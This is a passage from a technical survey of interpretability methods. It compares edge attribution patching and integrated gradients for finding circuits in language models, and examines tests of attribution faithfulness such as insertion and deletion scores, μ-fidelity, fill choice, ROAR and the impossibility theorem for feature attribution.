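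Whether removing connections or using IG takes less compute depends on the question. For a single connection, removing it and running the network once is faster than calculating an integral and gives the exact effect. If each of $d$ units in one layer connects to each of $d$ units in the next, testing every connection separately takes $d^2$ runs, whereas IG needs about $d$ gradients for each point on the path. But $d$ runs are enough to find how the second layer responds to each unit in the first, since each run shows the response of the whole second layer.

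### Selecting edges that form a circuit

Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave parts of a circuit disconnected from the rest. A component without incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted information, and one without outgoing edges cannot affect the output. Hanna and colleagues remove such components and their edges before testing a circuit.

To lose fewer edges this way, they build the circuit backwards from the output:

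1. Start with the output node alone.
2. Among the unused edges that lead into a node of the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score.
3. Add the component at the start of that edge, if it is new, and repeat step 2 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every component then has a route to the output, although some may lack a route from the input. The procedure selects edges greedily without recalculating scores, so it can select the edges of two components that perform the same function. Greedy PIG would reduce this redundancy because it recalculates scores in each round.

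The absolute value matters because some components work against the correct answer. Selecting only edges with positive scores gives a circuit that does better on the task but leaves out part of what the model does.

### Testing a circuit

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompts with corrupted information on every edge outside the circuit. They rescale the result so that the intact model scores 1 and the fully corrupted model scores 0:

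$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{G(S) - G(\varnothing)}{G(N) - G(\varnothing)}.$$

On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small has an average output of 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with an output of 3.23 has a faithfulness of 0.85, which was the target for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges disappeared when the researchers removed the unconnected parts. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, so these circuits lacked it. But on the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

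Hanna and colleagues also show that judging a circuit by its resemblance to a known one is risky. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built circuit for the Mary and John task had a faithfulness of 0.

### Benchmark results

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common set of models and tasks for comparing such methods. It tests circuits of different sizes and plots faithfulness against size. The area between this curve and 1 is low when the circuits behave like the full model, and the area under the curve is high when the circuits strongly favour the correct answer.

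Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on private test data. The table shows some of them, with averages over all 11 combinations of task and model:

| Task and model | Distance from 1: EAP | Distance from 1: EAP-IG | Area under curve: EAP | Area under curve: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
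| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Average of 11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.56 |

EAP-IG has a larger area under the curve in all 11 cases. But its average distance from 1 is only slightly smaller, and that advantage comes entirely from Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task. EAP is closer to the full model on both Llama-3.1 tasks in the table.

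The two measures must refer to different circuits. If the area under a curve is 3.20, the area between the curve and 1 is at least 2.20, yet the table gives 0.04 for the same method, task and model. Selecting edges by signed scores favours those that push towards the correct answer, while selecting by absolute scores also includes edges that push against it. An area of 3.20 means that the circuits favour "Mary" far more strongly than the full model does, so they explain the full model poorly.

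Exact patching of single edges does not always score higher than EAP-IG. On the Mary and John task, its area under the curve was 2.30 with GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but 1.21 with Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG. Exact patching measures the effect of removing one edge from an otherwise intact model. The test removes nearly all the edges at once, so measuring each edge's individual effect exactly need not give the best circuit.

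Teams in the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe improved both scoring and selection. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those from a method that learns which edges to prune. This gave the largest area under the curve in all three cases the team entered, including 2.43 for GPT-2 small. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between random samples of the prompts, then chose the circuit with an integer program instead of a greedy procedure. This reduced the distance from 1 slightly in several cases but raised it to 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG had 0.14.

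*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP as a substitute for IG. RelP changes how gradients pass through the network instead of averaging them over several prompts. The paper reports that RelP works well on the same benchmark for edges between large components.

### Circuits with known answers

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits, so the circuits a method finds can be compared directly with the true ones. Arad and colleagues report that EAP-IG had no advantage over EAP on InterpBench, scoring 0.71 against 0.73 (higher is better). A slower variant that blends activations instead of prompts scored 0.81.

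*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the errors on 16 of these transformers. Missing edges made up 72% of the errors for EAP and 75% for EAP-IG. This suggests that a circuit from either method may be incomplete even when most of its edges are correct.

Methods for explaining graph neural networks can also be used to look for circuits, since a circuit is a subgraph. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adapts PGExplainer, a relative of GNNExplainer that trains one network to predict edge masks for many graphs. It also trains a graph-learning model to recognise circuit edges. This model's median probability of ranking a random circuit edge above a random non-circuit edge was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a control. The gain is small, and it is unclear whether a model trained on small transformers would work on large language models.

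### Errors that come from other components

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study why gradient estimates go wrong, using single components instead of edges. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the main error of the gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the model's output with respect to that activation. One might expect this error to depend mainly on the curvature of the component itself. But the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. The error therefore comes mostly from how later components respond to the change.

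This term can be calculated and added to the estimate as a correction. A version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the hardest test on smaller models, it was more accurate than IG and used less than a third of the compute. The better estimates also helped to recover known circuits. But even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of patching one component at a time.

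That can be misleading when a model has backups. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and others take over if the first group fails. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the main group lowered the output by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they held some later heads at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the main group's effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

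JuntaLearner searches over sets of heads. It gives each head a trainable number, draws random sets, favouring heads with high numbers, and measures how much the output falls when it patches the whole set. It then raises the numbers of heads in sets that had a large effect. The sets start large to reveal joint effects. They shrink during training to separate the important heads from the rest.

On five tasks with three language models, JuntaLearner was better than EAP-IG at finding attention heads whose removal destroyed performance on the chosen task but did less damage to the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it only on heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144, compared with 32,491 edges.

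## Testing whether the selected subset explains the prediction

The usual way to test a selected subset is to keep only its features, run the network again and measure how much of the prediction remains. Tests based on this idea differ in what fills the rest of the image, how the subset's size is measured, and whether they also cover the features outside it.

### Information curves

The XRAI paper introduced two such tests in 2019, which Kapishnikov and colleagues call information curves. Each photograph goes through the same steps:

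1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Sharpen the highest-ranked part and leave the rest blurred, as in a portrait with an out-of-focus background.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. Save the result in the compressed image format WebP, and divide the file size by that of the original photograph.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with larger and larger parts, and plot the network's performance against the relative file size.

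The softmax information curve shows the probability of the original class as a share of its value on the original photograph. The accuracy information curve shows the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly. The final score is the area under the curve, so a method scores well if the network recovers while the file is still small.

File size is a rough measure of information. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred it to a pixel count because a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of fur with the same number of pixels. A pixel count would also penalise methods that produce connected regions, since a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the image.

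| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

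XRAI has the highest score in three columns and Grad-CAM in one, and they are never more than 0.017 apart. Both methods draw connected regions, which compress well, so using file size probably accounts for some of their lead over IG. The edge detector ignores the network, yet it beats IG with a black baseline in the second column.

### Insertion, deletion and the area under G

Axiotis and colleagues adapted the softmax information curve to test Greedy PIG. They count the features kept instead of measuring file size, start from a grey image instead of a blurred one, and plot the class probability itself. Counting features makes the test usable for table columns and graph edges, which have no file size. It also removes the penalty for scattered pixels, which helps methods that rank colour values individually, as Greedy PIG does.

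They define the quality of a ranking at size $k$ as the value of its first $k$ features, divided by the best value that any subset of that size can reach. Nobody can compute the best value for a photograph, so their overall measure is simply the area under $G$ as $k$ grows. This is an insertion score with a grey starting image. If $P_k$ contains the first $k$ features of the ranking, the insertion and deletion scores are

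$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} G(P_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} G(N \setminus P_k).$$

Researchers who work on text use the same quantities under other names. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe comprehensiveness, which equals $G(N) - \text{Del}$, and sufficiency, which equals $G(N) - \text{Ins}$ and should be low. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency therefore equals insertion minus deletion.

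The two halves of this difference can favour opposite subsets. Take the earlier model with two copies of a strong feature and one weak feature, $0.9\max(s_1, s_2) + 0.1\,s_3$, and compare two subsets of size two:

| Subset | Output if we keep only the subset | Output if we remove the subset |
|---|---|---|
| One copy and the weak feature | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Both copies | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A test of sufficiency prefers the first subset, and a test of comprehensiveness prefers the second.

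Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals also occur between each of these tests and a third, which checks how well the scores predict changes in the output. They argue that the vague requirement that an explanation match the model's behaviour means something different under each test, so a user has to justify the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. For example, a US lender that refuses credit must send a notice listing the principal reasons, and one bank proposed choosing these by their average Shapley contribution. They conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind this ranking and leaves others open.

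### Scoring a search by the quantity it maximises

Greedy PIG searches for subsets with a high $G$, and its main test on photographs is the area under $G$. Region searches such as LiMA likewise optimise nearly the same quantity that insertion and deletion scores measure, and *PhaseWin* describes region search as highly aligned with these tests. A high score may therefore show only that the search optimised its objective well.

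One way to check is to use a measure that the search does not optimise. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proposed a correlation that later papers call μ-fidelity. The tester draws many random subsets $u$ of a fixed size $d$, removes each one from the full input, and compares the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores $a_i$:

$$\mu\text{-fidelity} = \operatorname*{Corr}_{|u| = d}\left(\sum_{i \in u} a_i,\; G(N) - G(N \setminus u)\right).$$

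*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) contrasts μ-fidelity with insertion and deletion, which measure areas under curves. μ-fidelity is high if the scores predict the effects of random removals, even if the top-ranked features don't preserve the prediction.

The results on correctly classified ImageNet photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14 look very different under the two measures. IGOS++ is a successor to I-GOS.

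| Method | Insertion | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.172 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.151 |
| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.179 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.188 |
| IG | 0.421 | 0.189 |

Greedy search scores much higher than the other methods on insertion but lower than both the plain gradient and IG on μ-fidelity. The three methods with the lowest insertion scores have the three highest μ-fidelity scores.

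This doesn't prove that the gradients explain the network better. The gap between IG and greedy search is only 0.015, and the table gives no margins of error. All the correlations are low, and one of 0.189 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the drops. On another version of CLIP, which uses ResNet-101, greedy search scored 0.210, slightly above the plain gradient (0.208) and IG (0.205). IGOS++ had the highest μ-fidelity there (0.222) but the lowest insertion score. *Less is More* also reports mixed results for LiMA, with a μ-fidelity 85% higher than a rival's in one comparison and 0.9% lower in another.

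μ-fidelity has its own bias, because it adds up scores. *Less is More* objects that a network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs. In the model with two copies, the Shapley values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If we remove one feature at a time, the output drops by 0, 0 and 0.1, so the features with the highest scores cause the smallest drops and μ-fidelity is $-1$. If we remove two at a time, removing both copies lowers the output by 0.9 and each other pair lowers it by 0.1. The summed scores are 0.90 for the copies and 0.55 for each other pair, so μ-fidelity is $+1$. The same scores thus get the worst and the best possible result, depending on $d$.

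A search method also has to convert its ranking into numbers before anyone can compute this correlation. Two conversions of the same ranking can give different correlations, even though the insertion and deletion scores stay the same.

### Is the circularity a fault?

μ-fidelity does not escape the circularity either, since one can design scores to maximise it. For $d = 1$, it is enough to set each feature's score to the drop its removal causes, which gives a correlation of 1. For larger $d$, one can fit the scores to the sampled drops by linear regression.

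Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable if one can search directly for the explanation that maximises it. They also point out the reverse: for any attribution method, one can invent a measure that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. Their experiment used a model that classifies film reviews, with an average of 19 words per sentence. A beam search built a ranking word by word, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step, whereas greedy search keeps only one. The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

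| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

A measure can stop being informative once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. On average, the rankings found by search also did well on other measures. They were competitive in tests with known answers, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited oddities of the model. But a sentence of 19 words has far fewer subsets than a photograph with 150,528 colour values, and the adversarial masks in I-GOS show that the problem occurs with images.

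Axiotis and colleagues can reply more directly that their stated goal is to preserve the output with few features, so the curve measures success by definition. This seems right for comparing two searches with the same goal, such as greedy search and PhaseWin, but it is a weaker defence of comparisons with IG, which has a different goal. The reply also doesn't establish that the network relied on the selected features when given the whole photograph. That would require the network's output on a mostly grey or blurred image to be informative about how it processes the original.

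### Unfamiliar images and the choice of fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the results depend on the fill. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with fills such as zeros, noise and local averages. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill.

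Even a linear model shows why. Suppose its slopes are 3 and 1 and the input is (1, 5). Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 3 for feature 1 and by 5 for feature 2, so feature 2 matters more. If the tester instead adds random noise with an average of 1/2, the average changes are 1.5 and 0.5, so feature 1 matters more. For linear models, Picard and colleagues state that IG and several related methods minimise the deletion score with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad minimise it with added noise. (As printed, their noise is always positive, so it raises the output for features with positive slopes, and the ranking by slope would have to run in reverse. The two fills still require different rankings.)

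The insertion rankings looked more stable, but worryingly, this is because an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and so favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again, whatever the fill. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unfamiliar by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from familiar ones.

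Sharp heat maps also score better on deletion, while spread-out ones score better on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid for its HSIC method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

A fill may itself give the network evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues showed networks an image made entirely of fill, the networks predicted some class with high confidence for most of the fills. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images. Picard and colleagues instead create a fill by adjusting an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are all zero. This fill achieved a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar, but each network needs its own,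 which makes scores harder to compare across networks.

A generative model that fills in a plausible background can produce more natural images, but it may restore the evidence the tester removed. Picard and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the tester removes the snow, the generative model adds it again because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The network still predicts a husky, which wrongly suggests that the snow was unimportant. If the tester removes the dog, the generative model may add even more snow.

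### Evidence in the shape of the mask

A mask can also add evidence that was not in the photograph. Suppose we give a letter-recognition network a photograph of a plain white wall. If we keep an L-shaped group of pixels and fill the rest with black, the input becomes a white L on a black background. $G$ for the class "L" is then high because of the subset's shape, although the wall has no letter on it.

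The same thing can happen when the tester removes an object. If the tester cuts the sea snake out of the photograph along its outline and fills the gap with grey, the network may recognise the silhouette. The deletion score would then suggest that the snake's pixels hardly mattered. Methods that rank image regions may be especially prone to this because their regions often follow the outlines of objects.

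The interpolated fill in the ROAD test should help because it blends into its surroundings, which makes the outline harder to see. Another check is to apply the same mask to an unrelated photograph, such as one of plain sand. If the probability of "sea snake" rises there too, at least part of the effect comes from the mask.

### Retraining, image grids and randomised weights

Hooker and colleagues designed a test, ROAR, that avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls.

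ROAR retrains the model after removing features, so it tests a different network. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave it out of their analysis, which covers tests of a fixed model. The difference matters when features are redundant. Suppose a model uses only feature 1, and feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1. If we remove feature 1 and retrain, the new model can use feature 2 and loses no accuracy. The test would make feature 1 look unimportant, even though the original model depended on it entirely.

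Retraining can also make the problem with mask shapes worse. If an attribution method always marks the top left corner for cats and the top right corner for dogs, the retrained network can learn to tell the animals apart from the position of the removed region alone. The risk is smaller when the tester removes the same columns from every row of a table, as Axiotis and colleagues did with the advertising data, because the missing columns then carry no information about any particular row.

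The image-grid test, which Greedy PIG passed more often than IG, doesn't require removing any part of the input. The tester knows which quadrant contains each object, but the network may still use the other quadrants. For example, an animal in one quadrant can lower the probability of another class, and a correct attribution would then give that quadrant a negative score. A grid of four photographs is also unlike most training images.

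Another group of tests changes the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's layers with random ones, and also trained networks on random labels. If a heat map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that IG with black and white baselines passes a visual version of this test on handwritten digits. IG highlighted the digit when the network was trained on correct labels, and scattered pixels when it was trained on random labels.

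They infer that XRAI also depends on the network, because it uses IG scores. However, XRAI's segments come from the photograph alone, so XRAI might still outline recognisable objects when the network is random. A method may also pass the test, because its output changes with the weights, but still describe the network badly.

### The impossibility theorem

The tests so far compare one attribution method with another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead examines whether a user can use the scores to answer a specific question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's predicted chance of approval.

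Consider three models with a single feature. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and each model's output follows straight lines between the points in the table:

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 0.5 for all three models. But near the input, a small increase in the feature raises the output of one model, lowers that of another, and has no effect on the third. The user cannot tell from the score which of these is happening.

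The theorem extends this example to any number of features. It makes two assumptions about the feature and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The possible models include those that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

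The attribution method must satisfy completeness and a mild form of linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Completeness then makes that score equal to the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and still give the feature any score by changing the function further away.

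A user who sees only the scores must therefore respond the same way to two models that behave differently. If a rule recognises every falling model with at least 90% probability, there is a rising model that it recognises with at most 10% probability. A rule that ignores the scores and answers "falling" 90% of the time does equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a similar result for groups of features, so seeing the scores of a whole region does not solve the problem.

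IG and the Shapley value satisfy both conditions. Guided IG violates the stronger form of linearity but satisfies this one, since every path method gives the same scores when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Axiotis and colleagues cite the theorem as a weakness of IG, but it also affects Greedy PIG. Although Greedy PIG's scores are not complete in general, they equal the IG scores on sums of one-feature functions, so it fails on the same pairs of models.

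The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's attributions to predict whether increasing a single feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to changes of up to 10% of that feature's range. IG and Shapley estimates did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test may be unusually hard because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely affects a classification much.

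### Does evaluating subsets directly help?

Knowing every value of $G$ would not answer the applicant's question either. The three models in the table have the same set function, which is 0 for the empty set and 0.5 for the single feature. A subset test sets a feature only to its input value or its baseline value, so it can't show what a model outputs when the feature is 1.2.

Direct evaluation does answer questions about subsets. If the user wants to know whether the output would stay the same with a region greyed out, one run of the network answers the question, and the theorem doesn't apply. Direct evaluation can also reveal effects that a single score hides. In the earlier model $s_1(s_2 - s_3)$, for example, feature 1 scores 0 but can change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had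 no effect. The example shows that this kind of inference is invalid.

For questions about nearby values, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on those values. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one can draw random values near the current one and check whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ runs detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with a probability of at least

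$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. Ten features that change together need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A brute-force test of this kind is practical for a handful of columns in a loan application, but not for joint changes to all 50 regions of a photograph.
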